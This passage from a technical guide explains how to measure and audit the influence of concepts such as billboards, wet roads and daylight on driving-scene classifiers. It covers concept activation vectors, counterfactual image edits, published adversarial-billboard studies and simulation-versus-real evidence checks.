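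Even the average derivative is not yet fit for comparing two concepts. It gives the change in output per unit of distance in activation space, and adding a billboard to a scene may move the activations much further than wetting the road does. One way to correct for this is to measure the distance d between images with and without the concept along its own vector:

d = (average of v · f<sub>l</sub>(x) over concept images) − (average over comparison images).

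The product d × S(x) then estimates how much the class score would change if the concept went from absent to present. In the example, wet surface still leads, but by a factor of about 6. If the billboard's distance had been 70, its product would have been larger, at 1.26.

This estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate over the whole distance, but a derivative describes only a tiny step. Pfau and colleagues instead take steps of several sizes along the CAV and average the change in output (cited in Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*). Their method is probably the better choice for a distance of 10 units.

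Engineers also need to choose which output to differentiate. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a billboard that raises the "wet" and "dry" scores equally has no effect on the answer. A sensible choice is therefore the winning class's score minus the runner-up's.

Averages can hide an influence that changes direction. If billboards raised "wet" by 0.5 in half of the images and lowered it by 0.5 in the rest, the average would be zero and the TCAV score 0.5, as if billboards had no influence. An incidental concept shouldn't change the answer in either direction, so engineers can average the absolute values of its derivatives, which gives 0.20 for the billboard in the table. A wet surface should raise "wet", so its derivatives should keep their signs, with negative values lowering the average. With only these two concepts, the difference D from the dominance definitions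 then averages 1.15 − 0.20 = 0.95. The average absolute value is never quite zero, even for a random direction, so the report should also give it for vectors trained on random images.

### What else the vector contains

In practice, the vector named "billboard" represents whatever differs between the two sets of images. The analysis above assumes that this difference is billboards.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show this for a simple kind of CAV, the average activations of the concept images minus those of the comparison images. Let the concept images come from a population with mean μ<sub>C</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>C</sub>, and the comparison images from one with mean μ<sub>N</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>N</sub>. With n<sub>C</sub> and n<sub>N</sub> images, the vector has

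mean μ<sub>C</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>C</sub>/n<sub>C</sub> + Σ<sub>N</sub>/n<sub>N</sub>.

Using more images shrinks the covariance, so repeated runs agree better, but the vector's mean still depends on μ<sub>N</sub>. If the concept images are wet roads and the comparison images are random holiday photographs, the vector partly represents "road", no matter how many images are used. Other ways of computing the vector don't necessarily help. With equal numbers of concept and comparison images, a faster method called FastCAV gives the same vector at exactly half the length. Schnoor and colleagues find that ridge regression, a common way to train a separator, gives nearly the same direction if its penalty on large weights is strong.

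Plausible TCAV scores can be misleading, as an example from Nicolson and colleagues shows. They trained vectors for medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma. The separators reached only 50 to 65% accuracy against random comparison images, and 60 to 75% against images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. With the expert-labelled images, vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any others, probably because they shared the same comparison images. The TCAV scores had looked sensible, with high values for irregular features in malignant lesions, and many agreed across layers, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the medical concepts.

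Using comparison images that differ from the concept images only in the concept avoids this problem. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made such sets in the driving simulator CARLA for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, for example the same street with and without a pedestrian. An engineer could render the same road wet and dry, then check that the vector also separates wet roads from dry ones in real photographs. For closely related concepts, such as wet and icy asphalt, Kim and colleagues train the vector on images of one concept against images of the other instead of random images. The resulting relative CAV shows which of the two concepts an image is closer to, so its score doesn't measure the influence of either concept alone.

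#### Concepts that share a direction

If two concepts occur together in the training data, their vectors may overlap. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn shapes. In one dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red, and the network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. It correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so it probably did not rely on colour. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score for that class because its vector overlapped with the vector for "triangle".

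Cosine similarity measures the overlap. It is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions. When red and triangle always appeared together, the similarity of their vectors approached 1. The vectors of mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

In a classifier trained on the company's city footage, the vectors for "sky" and "billboard" may overlap in the same way. A high score for "billboard" may come from the part of its vector that represents darkness, and a high score for "sky" may come from billboards. Adding up the influence of both would count the shared part twice. Engineers should report the similarity of every safety-relevant concept to every incidental one. If two vectors overlap, they can retrain them on images that contain only one of the two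 concepts. If the vectors still overlap, the network itself may represent the two concepts together. In that case, engineers should report a joint figure for both and can't claim that one dominates the other.

It also helps to check a vector visually by sorting images by how similar their activations are to it, as Kim and colleagues do. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. If sorting daytime street scenes by the "billboard" vector brings up tunnels and underpasses, the vector encodes darkness.

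#### Backgrounds and positions

A concept vector can also pick up the backgrounds of the concept images. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. For more than 50 concepts and seven networks, they measured how much the area marked by the concept vector overlapped the object's true area. Roads were among the backgrounds that repeatedly reduced this overlap. For street signs, the overlap with one type of vector was 5.3% lower on roads than on arbitrary backgrounds, even though street signs usually stand beside roads. Schwalbe and colleagues say that label noise cannot fully explain such drops.

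Training the vectors on randomised backgrounds improved the results on new backgrounds with little or no loss in performance on ordinary images, and one new background per image was enough. If this training removes the drop in performance, the drop came from the concept images, but if the drop persists, the network itself may represent the concept less well in that setting. The experiments measured how well the vectors locate objects, not TCAV scores, so it is still unknown how far background bias would shift a dominance figure.

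Position can enter a vector in the same way. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid with several numbers at each location, and a CAV for that layer has the same layout. Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the CAV at each location (i, j),

s<sub>ij</sub> = √(v<sub>ij1</sub>² + v<sub>ij2</sub>² + … + v<sub>ijD</sub>²),

where D is the number of values per location. A map of s<sub>ij</sub> shows which parts of the image affect the derivative. If every billboard in the concept images stands on the right, the map will be close to zero on the left, and the score will say little about billboards there.

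Some concepts should produce an uneven map. Asphalt belongs in the lower half of a front camera's image, so "wet surface" should have its largest values there. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking this map for concepts that can appear anywhere. In the melanoma study, they also flipped the concept images at random, which made the separators more accurate. Engineers can mirror images of billboards, but they should not mirror speed-limit signs because the digits would become unreadable.

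### Layers, reruns and unused concepts

A CAV belongs to one layer, and results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues examined ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and found that "striped" appeared to raise the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. The separators were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, so all of them contained information about stripes. They attribute the difference to layers representing different aspects of a concept.

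They measure agreement as |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers whose score lies above the random baseline. Four layers out of four give 1, three out of four give 0.5 and two out of four give 0. The average was 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50, but 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. Layers therefore usually agree, though an engineer who tests many concepts should expect a few contradictions. It helps to measure several layers and report them all. Someone who measures ten layers and reports only one can often choose the result, so the choice of layers belongs in the test plan. Kim and colleagues think layers near the output show more direct influence, which is a reason to include them.

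Retraining the separator can also turn the vector, especially with few concept images. Mikriukov and colleagues, most of whom worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, measure this as

stability = separability × consistency.

Separability is the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of separators that distinguish the concept from all other concepts. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. If separability is 0.90 but consistency is only 0.40, stability is their product, 0.36. The separators distinguish the concept well but use different directions, so the derivatives along those directions may differ.

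Mikriukov and colleagues found that vectors may be more stable when they have fewer dimensions, which engineers can achieve by pooling activations before they train the separator. For layers near the input, they recommend gradient smoothing, which typically means averaging the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of an image. Brown and Kvinge found that adding random noise to the concept images noticeably changed the TCAV scores. Dashboard cameras produce a lot of noise at night, so the concept images should come from the camera that the vehicle will use.

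Finally, a high separator accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Theodoridis and colleagues studied small vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In some cases the activations clearly separated images with and without a feature, but the model still answered wrongly. Reporting only that "wet surface" is detectable with 95% accuracy in some layer therefore gives no evidence of dominance. The derivative is better evidence of use, and concept erasure, in which developers remove the information and observe the output, is more direct still.

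Theodoridis and colleagues also found that separability fell quickly with distance to the object. A vector trained on stop signs at 10 metres may therefore work poorly at 60 metres, and engineers should test it separately at each distance the requirement covers.

### BaTCAVe and the uncertainty of a score

Retraining a separator 500 times gives a rough idea of how uncertain a score is. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, estimate the uncertainty directly. Their method, BaTCAVe, starts from a broad probability distribution over possible vectors and uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to those that separate the concept images from the comparison images well. Because the exact result is intractable, BaTCAVe approximates it. It then draws R vectors v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>R</sub> and computes the average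 score over n test images:

s̄ = (number of pairs of image x and vector v<sub>r</sub> with ∇h(f<sub>l</sub>(x)) · v<sub>r</sub> > 0) / (R × n).

The spread of the scores gives a standard deviation. Sagar and colleagues combine it with the separator's accuracy on images held back from training:

- If accuracy is low, the vectors don't capture the concept, and nobody should trust the score.
- If accuracy is high but the standard deviation is also high, several explanations fit the images. The concept and its comparison set may be too similar, or the images may lack variety, and the method can't tell which.
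- If accuracy is high and the standard deviation is low, they consider the score highly trustworthy.

They leave the thresholds to the user and suggest stricter ones for approving a vehicle than for debugging a factory robot.

In one test, a simulated robot arm lifted a cube. For upward movement, the cube's measured state scored 0.98 ± 0.10, and the gripper's orientation scored 0.42 ± 0.49. A standard deviation of 0.49 is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so nearly all the individual orientation scores must have been close to 0 or 1, rather than moderate as the mean alone would suggest.

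In another test, similar to the billboard problem, Sagar and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, using 175 images with an obstacle and 175 without. Its network reached 100% accuracy on their validation images. They then asked 20 engineering students what the network had learned, and many guessed that it distinguished orange from everything else. BaTCAVe identified darkness instead. To check this, Sagar and colleagues gradually changed the brightness of the box in the images, and the resulting changes in the network's confidence supported darkness as an important concept. When they retrained only the last layer, orange became more prominent. I would put more weight on the darkness result than on any score in the paper, because it doesn't depend on a CAV alone.

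Sagar and colleagues' simulated driving test is weaker. A concept of "black shades" scored 0 at the last convolutional layer and 0.822 at a later layer, so they conclude that the steering errors did not originate in the convolutional part. But Nicolson and colleagues showed that scores can differ between layers for other reasons, and black shades are only a stand-in for the road. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of an explanation depends on which concepts the user tests, and that distant traffic cones cover too few pixels to test well.

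BaTCAVe still counts signs and ignores magnitudes, so in the invented example it could give the billboard a score of 0.95 with a small standard deviation, making a negligible influence look both large and certain. Engineers can fix this by computing d × S(x) for every sampled vector and reporting the average and spread of the results. Sampling cannot reveal an overlap between concepts, however, because a vector that mixes billboards with darkness can still be estimated precisely.

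### Judging a reported score

An assessor often receives scores from the company being assessed, which has an interest in passing. Brown and Kvinge showed that small changes to the concept images can make an irrelevant concept look important or an important one look irrelevant. Schnoor and colleagues showed that someone who controls the concept vector can raise or lower the scores. Neither method requires changing the classifier. The assessor should therefore choose a fresh set of concept and comparison images, keep it from the developer until the classifier is final, and recompute the vectors from the network's activations.

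The same assessor can use this checklist for a reported concept score:

| What to check | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the report include the concept and comparison images, and do the two sets differ in little besides the concept? | Disregard the score until someone repeats it with matched images |
| Does the separator do well on images held back from training, at every distance and in every light that the requirement covers? | Limit the claim to the conditions in which it does |
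| Does the score differ from that of vectors trained on random images, after correction for the number of concepts tested? | Treat the influence as unproven, which is not the same as absent |
| Does the figure measure the size of the influence, on a scale that allows comparison between concepts? | Don't use it to claim dominance |
| Do several layers, chosen in advance, agree on the direction? | Report the disagreement and draw no conclusion from the most favourable layer |
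| Are the vectors for safety-relevant and incidental concepts clearly different from each other? | Collect images that separate the concepts, or report their joint influence |
| Does the result hold with new backgrounds, and does the position map fit the concept? | Retrain the vector on varied backgrounds and positions |
| Does the safety-relevant group still lead by the margin when its influence is at the low end of its uncertainty and that of the incidental group at the high end? | Collect more varied images, and withhold a pass in the meantime |
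| Does changing the concept in the image change the output as the score predicts? | Trust the changed images over the score |

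## Measuring influence by changing the image, including its advertising

The most direct way to test a concept's influence is to change the concept in an image and run the classifier again. An assessor needs only the finished classifier and a set of photographs to do this, not access to the network's activations.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether billboards influence the lighting classifier. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to an object or a type of surface, marks the billboard. An inpainting model then fills the marked area with plausible background, such as the wall behind it. The engineer runs the classifier on the original image and on the edited copy (the counterfactual image), and records both answers and the scores behind them. Over n such pairs,

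flip rate = (number of pairs in which the two answers differ) / n.

A billboard is an incidental concept, so its flip rate should be close to zero. For a safety-relevant concept, the flip rate should be high if the edit changes the correct label. For example, when an engineer turns a wet road into a dry one, the road-condition classifier should nearly always change its output. The two rates belong in separate columns of a report because a flip is a fault in the first case but correct behaviour in the second.

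The flip rate misses any influence too small to change the answer. Suppose "night" leads "day" by 4.0 points in an image with a billboard and by 0.5 points without it. The answer is "night" both times, although the billboard accounted for most of the lead. Engineers should therefore also record the change in the lead, which is 3.5 points here. They can use this change in the dominance definitions, where R(x) is the change when they alter all the safety-relevant concepts together and N(x) is the change when they alter all the incidental ones.

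*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure, the causal concept effect. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, this is the absolute value of the average, over all images, of the output with the concept minus the output without it. Opposite changes cancel out, so if adding a billboard changes 30 of 100 answers from 0 to 1 and another 20 from 1 to 0, the flip rate is 50% but the causal concept effect is only 10%. The flip rate is the better measure for an incidental concept, which should not change the answer in either direction.

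Engineers should both add and remove a concept, because the results can differ. In one of Zablocki and colleagues' examples, a classifier recognised images containing a red metal object. Removing red objects changed its output, but adding a red object that wasn't metal had no effect.

Testers should also edit several concepts at once. If a street has three lit billboards and any one of them is enough to make the classifier answer "night", removing only one will not change the answer. Zablocki and colleagues measured what made a classifier label portraits "old". Glasses alone had an effect of 10.5% and a receding hairline alone 6.5%, but changing both together had an effect of 24.6%, well above their sum of 17%.

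### Removing objects from driving scenes

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects on a larger scale. They tested Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, which predicts a car's path from camera images. From each of 210 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, they took one front-camera image containing many objects. They removed each detected object in turn and used a generative model to fill the gap. Their main measure is the average distance in metres between the paths predicted before and after the removal.

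The table shows how often each type of object had the largest effect in its scene.

| Object | Scenes in which it ranked first | Share of the 210 scenes | Share of its own appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 78 | 37.1% | 5.0% |
| Person | 48 | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| Traffic light | 41 | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Truck | 30 | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| Bus | 9 | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0.5% | 3.6% |
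| Tennis racket | 1 | 0.5% | 100.0% |

Cars rank first most often largely because there are so many of them. A given bus or truck is much more likely to rank first than a given car, which fits the finding that objects with larger outlines tended to have larger effects. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked ones 13,932.

Some results make sense for driving. Among the 119 traffic lights whose colour Panda and colleagues could detect, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Others are harder to defend, such as the tennis racket and a scene in which a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

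Removing the object brought the model's best predicted path closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of cases (1,468 of 2,975 objects). Panda and colleagues read this as a sign that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical objects, but random shifts of the path would produce roughly the same split. Among the objects with the largest effects, the size of the shift had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether accuracy improved. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the objects were misleading the model. It does show that engineers can't judge an object's influence by accuracy, because an object can strongly affect the output and make it either better or worse.

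The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, so Panda and colleagues ran it three times with different random seeds. Fewer than 6% of objects kept the same rank. This is unsurprising for the many objects with tiny effects (about 5 centimetres or less for a quarter of the cars). But only 40% of the top three objects stayed in the top three, even by the more favourable of the paper's two figures. The averages for classes of objects are more credible than the ranking in any one scene. The test conditions were also unusual for the model, which received a single still image with its other cameras blanked out.

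An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so it lacks this source of instability. But the inpainting model can still fill the same gap differently each time, so it is worth making several edits of each image and reporting how much the result varies.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

Repainting larger objects has a greater effect, possibly because large vehicles matter more to the driving model, or because the model reacts to the larger repainted area. Panda and colleagues used photorealistic inpainting to reduce the model's reaction to the repainting itself, but they report no control that separates the two explanations.

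If an engineer covers a billboard with a grey box and the classifier's answer changes, the cause may be the missing billboard or the box itself, which resembles nothing in the training images. Inpainting looks more natural, but it can leave a seam, a blurred texture or an area with less camera noise than the rest of the picture. A network may respond to these traces even if people don't notice them.

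An edit can also remove too little. If the billboard's glow remains on the wet road below, the classifier may still use it, and the billboard will appear less influential than it is.

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that edits an image until a classifier changes its answer. On street scenes from BDD100K, the method altered most of the image, so the changed answer can't be attributed to any one concept.

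Several controls can reveal such problems:

- Run the image through the editing software without asking for a change. The classifier's answer should stay the same.
- Repaint a patch of wall or foliage of the same size as the billboard. This sham edit measures how often repainting alone changes the answer.
- Copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area, then check that the two images are identical there.
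- Paste the original billboard back into the edited image. The original answer should return.
- Repeat the test with different editing software. A flip that occurs with only one program is suspect.

The sham edit is probably the most useful of these, because it gives a baseline for the result. Suppose removing billboards flips 30 of 200 answers. If the sham edit, repainting patches of wall, flips 2, billboards probably do influence the classifier. If the sham edit flips 24, the test has mostly measured the classifier's sensitivity to repainting. The engineer should make both edits to the same photographs, so that differences between photographs can't explain the result.

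### Searching for a bias nobody listed

An engineer has to think of billboards before removing them from an image to test their influence. Another approach searches for a small, meaningful change to the image that reverses the classifier's answer. If the search keeps adding or removing the same thing, that thing may be a cue missing from the list of concepts.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, developed such a method at the French car-parts supplier Valeo. It represents a street scene as 40 ellipses, called blobs, most of which correspond to objects or regions. Each blob has a position, size, shape and angle, and a list of numbers describing its appearance. A generator network turns the blobs into an image. If z is the set of blob values for the edited scene and z<sub>0</sub> the set for the original, the search minimises

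(penalty if the classifier does not give the target answer) + λ × (distance between z and z<sub>0</sub>).

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the blob values, which favours changing only a few blobs. λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. Without the requirement to stay within realistic images, the search could end in an adversarial example, an image with changes that are too small for people to see but still reverse the classifier's answer. Those changes would not show how billboards or cars affect the answer.

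Before the search begins, the method reconstructs the original photograph from blobs. Zemni and colleagues require the classifier to give the same answer for the reconstruction as for the photograph, which is the first control in the list above. They adjust the reconstruction until the classifier's activations for it match those for the photograph. The reconstruction is therefore a good starting point for this classifier, but another classifier would need its own.

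Engineers can also restrict the search to particular blobs. In one scene, a classifier did not predict "stop" although the car in front seemed to be braking. When Zemni and colleagues let the search alter only that car, it moved the car closer and made its brake lights clearer. They also let the search alter other vehicles instead, and unexpectedly found that a second car with lit brake lights was also enough to produce a "stop" prediction.

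#### Did people find the planted bias?

To test whether such images help people, Zemni and colleagues built a classifier with a known fault. It was supposed to judge whether the car could turn right, but they had labelled every training image with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right". They then showed 40 people photographs with the classifier's answers. Half the people also saw a counterfactual image for each photograph.

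Afterwards, participants predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs and described in their own words what they had understood about it.

| | With counterfactual images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned the left side | 65% | 0% |

Nobody found the bias from photographs and answers alone, but 13 of the 20 people who saw the edited images did. The study is small, and it used a crude test, counting a participant as having found the bias if the written answer contained the word "left". Still, the difference is hard to dismiss. The other 7 people missed a simple bias even after seeing the edited images, so a developer shouldn't rely on one person looking through them.

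Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, got a less encouraging result in a study of 240 people using computer-generated images. Counterfactual images helped people about as much as comparing images and the model's predictions, although they made some attributes easier to identify. The results may differ because a real street contains many more potential cues, so people learn less from comparison alone.

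#### Turning edited images into a ranked list

Zablocki and colleagues, who include some of the same Valeo researchers, automated the reading of counterfactual images. Their method has five stages:

1. A search such as Zemni and colleagues' produces pairs of original and edited images with different answers.
2. A vision-language model describes in words what changed in each pair.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the classifier's answers, and proposes general explanations.
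4. Another model checks which images contain each proposed concept. The method discards concepts with little statistical connection to the answers, then adds or removes the remaining ones in other images and measures their causal concept effect.
5. Users combine promising concepts and test them again.

The fourth stage is essential because the language models can produce false explanations. For the biased "turn right" classifier, the possible causes they listed included wet roads, street lamps and a bright dashboard. Three concepts remained with a measured effect: dense traffic (51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%).

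The planted bias came second on this list. Zablocki and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating the model should notice it immediately. That seems plausible, but unlike the 65% above, it is not a measurement. The 51% and 45% also overlap, because dense traffic often includes traffic in the left lane. To separate them, an engineer would have to add cars everywhere except on the left.

The language model's guesses never included the left-lane bias until the researchers added counterfactual images, and then about 20 pairs were enough to find it. With so few pairs needed, a developer could reasonably run such a search before finalising the list of concepts. Finding nothing would not prove the list complete, because the generator can only edit what it has learned to draw. If it draws billboards as blurred rectangles, the search may never change their content.

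### Changing only the advertisement

Billboards are unusually easy to test because an engineer can replace the advertisement without changing any other pixel in the photograph. The engineer marks the four corners of the panel, fits a new advertisement to that shape, and matches the photograph's blur, noise and exposure. Any resulting change in the classifier's output must come from the new advertisement or from traces of the edit.

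A billboard can influence a classifier by being present, by being bright or by what it shows, and each needs its own comparison. Here are invented results for the lighting classifier on 500 night photographs:

| Change to the panel | Answers that changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original advertisement, pasted back in | 4 | 0.8% |
| Different advertisement, equally bright | 9 | 1.8% |
| Photograph of a sunny beach, equally bright | 15 | 3.0% |
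| Original advertisement, lighting switched off | 70 | 14.0% |
| Panel and its mounting removed | 75 | 15.0% |

Pasting the original back in shows how many flips the editing itself causes. Switching off the panel has nearly the same effect as removing it, so most of the influence comes from brightness. The sunny beach has a smaller effect. The difference between 4 flips and 9 may be due to chance, and confidence bounds can help check this. A test that only swapped one bright advertisement for another would have missed the main fault.

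The choice of advertisements depends on the classifier. A picture of a snowy mountain is a good test for a road-condition classifier, and a round red logo is a good test for a traffic-sign classifier. A picture of a stop sign is suitable only after the requirement specifies whether the classifier or another component must recognise that the sign is not real.

The photographs also need to include places where billboards are rare. The classifier in the constructed example labeled the 11 p.m. photograph of the unlit country road "day". Adding a lit billboard to that photograph would change the label to "night", which is correct. The flip would still reveal a fault, because the correct label would depend on an advertisement. Engineers should therefore count flips in both directions, including those that improve accuracy.

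Digital billboards allow engineers to compare advertisements without editing images. If a billboard changes its advertisement every few seconds, a camera in a parked car can photograph the same street before and after a change. These pairs contain no editing traces and include the light that the panel casts on the road. Other traffic may move between the two photographs, so the engineer also needs pairs taken the same time apart while the advertisement stayed the same, for comparison.

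#### Advertisements designed to mislead

Researchers have long used advertising to attack driving systems. *Rogue Signs* (2018) showed that sign classifiers could mistake altered advertisements and logos for traffic signs. For *DeepBillboard* (2018), researchers designed billboard images to change the steering angle that networks predict, and tested them on recorded driving videos rather than on autonomous vehicles. For *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers drove behind a car carrying an altered lottery advertisement, and a commercial driver-assistance camera read numbers in the advertisement as speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h.

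These are worst cases, since the attackers chose the images to cause errors. They show that an advertisement can control a system's output, but not how often ordinary advertising does. The paired test above does measure this, but a flip rate of 1% for 500 ordinary advertisements is little evidence of how the classifier would respond to one designed to deceive it. A requirement that billboards "shall not change" the answer covers both kinds of advertisement, so a developer who tests only ordinary ones should limit the claim to those.

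#### Printed children and red lights in simulation

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how a moving simulated car responds to advertising. The benchmark, which runs in the CARLA simulator, has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change. In the ImageOnObject scenario, the change is a misleading picture on an advertisement or a bus stop, showing either a walking child, in one of two sizes, or a red traffic light. The car should ignore the picture and drive on.

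Gerstenecker and colleagues report no separate score for this scenario. They include it in a "robustness" group with roadworks outside the car's lane, obstacles that the car can pass and crowds on the pavement. Their score is the harmonic mean of a driving score and the share of routes that the car drives successfully. For the six models that use cameras, changes in the group's score ranged from an 8.4% drop to a 4.1% gain. Across all types of change, the seven learned models' scores dropped by an average of 16.3%.

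The seventh model, PlanT 2.0, had the largest drop in the robustness group, 13.7%. It receives object positions directly from the simulator rather than camera images, so printed pictures can't have caused the drop. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead describe it swerving around roadworks and a mailbox that did not block its path.

The group result is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the pictures had no effect on the models. A strong reaction to one printed red light could be lost in an average over five kinds of scenario. A driving score can also fail to reflect a brief mistake, such as when a model detects a red light for half a second but doesn't brake in time to affect the score.

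A harder scenario placed a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. The camera-based model SimLingo adjusted its path to the printed road and detected a car in the picture. PlanT 2.0 also failed, although its input did not include the print, so the unfamiliar obstacle must explain some of the failures. A plain wall of the same size would be the right comparison for measuring the picture's effect. The tests took place in simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

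### Light cannot be cut out

A billboard has edges, but daylight affects nearly every pixel. For a matte surface, the brightness that the camera records at a point p is roughly

I(p) = r(p) × L(p),

where r(p) is the share of light that the surface reflects and L(p) is the light that reaches it. Cutting the sky out of a daytime photograph removes the sky's own pixels but doesn't change L(p) on the road, the cars or the buildings. The classifier can still answer "day" from the sunlit asphalt. The test would then suggest that the sky has little influence, when the engineer has only removed one of many signs of daylight.

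Darkening the whole photograph doesn't turn it into a night scene either. Suppose a sunlit patch of road has a brightness of 200 and the shaded patch beside it 50. Dividing both by ten gives 20 and 5, so the sunlit patch is still four times as bright. The shadow also still points away from the sun. At night, the light would come from lamps and headlights, the shadows would fall elsewhere, and the image would be noisier.

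Engineers therefore need to relight the scene. Relighting software estimates the shapes and materials in a photograph and calculates how they would look under different light. A generative model can also turn a day scene into a night scene, but it may add lit windows, headlights and glowing advertisements because these usually appear in night photographs. Such an edit changes the required, permitted and forbidden concepts together, so engineers cannot use it to compare their influence.

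A simulator gives more control. An engineer can lower the sun and leave the road, buildings and cars as they are, as long as street lamps and headlights don't switch on automatically. Wet roads also call for a simulator, because a film of water changes how the whole road reflects the sky and the lamps.

Simulation also makes it possible to vary light and advertising independently. The following invented figures are the average lead of "night" over "day" in the lighting classifier's scores, for the same streets in all four conditions:

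| | Billboards off | Billboards lit |
|---|---|---|
| Sun high in the sky | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Sun far below the horizon | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Lowering the sun raises the score by 3.0 with the billboards off and by 5.0 with them lit, or 4.0 on average. Lighting the billboards raises it by 1.0 by day and by 3.0 at night, or 2.0 on average. Natural light therefore has twice as much influence as advertising, enough to satisfy many definitions of dominance. But with the billboards off at night, the lead is −1.0 and the classifier outputs "day", as in the country road example. Switching the billboards on changes the output, so the flip rate at night reveals a fault that the averages don't show.

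### Whether simulated images provide the same evidence

A simulated test is informative only if the classifier relies on the same features in rendered images as in photographs. If it recognises night by the billboards in photographs but by an unnaturally uniform sky in rendered images, the test may miss a fault that the classifier has on real roads. Comparing its outputs for the two kinds of image won't reveal this, since both may be "night".

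*C-DFF* (concept-decisive feature fidelity) compares the evidence instead. Its concept-importance formula is the one used earlier to define influence. The method needs pairs of real and synthetic images of the same scene, and it leaves the tested model unchanged.

For each image x, the method first searches for a small change that moves the model's output to a target value. If x′ is the changed image and s the output, the search minimises

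(s(x′) − s<sub>target</sub>)² + w × (average absolute change per pixel value) + λ × (differences between neighbouring pixels of x′).

The first term moves the output towards the target, the second keeps the change small, and the third keeps the image smooth. The decisive map shows how much each pixel has changed, averaged over its three colour values. The method then shrinks this map to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and a segmentation model assigns each cell to one of 19 concepts, such as road, building, sky or traffic sign.

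The importance of concept k, c<sub>k</sub>(x), is its average mass per cell, as before. For K concepts, the difference between a real image x<sub>r</sub> and its synthetic counterpart x<sub>s</sub> is

C-DFF = (1/K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> (c<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>r</sub>) − c<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>s</sub>))².

A score of zero means every concept had the same importance in both images. The individual differences c<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>s</sub>) − c<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>r</sub>) show which concepts gained or lost importance in simulation.

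#### Results for three driving models

The experiments use 2,126 pairs from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of them in a simulator. Of the three tested models, one predicts a steering angle, and the other two, both parts of the YOLOP network, predict the drivable area and the lane lines. The table gives the score that 90% of the test pairs stayed below, and the concepts whose importance changed most on average.

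| Model | 90th percentile of the score | More important in simulation | Less important in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.000436 | Terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | Traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) |
| Drivable area | 0.000167 | Car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | Building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | 0.0000453 | Wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | Terrain, fence, traffic sign |

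The scores look tiny because each one averages squared differences over 19 concepts. The steering model's score of 0.000436 is what would result if the importance of one concept changed by about 0.09 and the others stayed the same. For lane lines, the equivalent change is about 0.03.

For the steering model, the search typically missed its target output by 0.404 in a sample of 50 runs, but the paper's criterion for convergence was 0.08. Searches on the other two models came well within that criterion. The steering model's decisive maps, which have the largest differences, therefore show a change that usually fell short of the intended one.

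*C-DFF* concludes that matching outputs do not prove matching evidence. This is logically correct, and the shifts in the table show that evidence can change between real and synthetic images. A count of pairs with nearly identical outputs but clearly different evidence would support the point better than averages do. The method's pass thresholds are the 90th and 95th percentiles of scores on another part of the same data, so a pass means only that a pair is no worse than most of that data. Most pairs will therefore pass even if the simulator is poor throughout.

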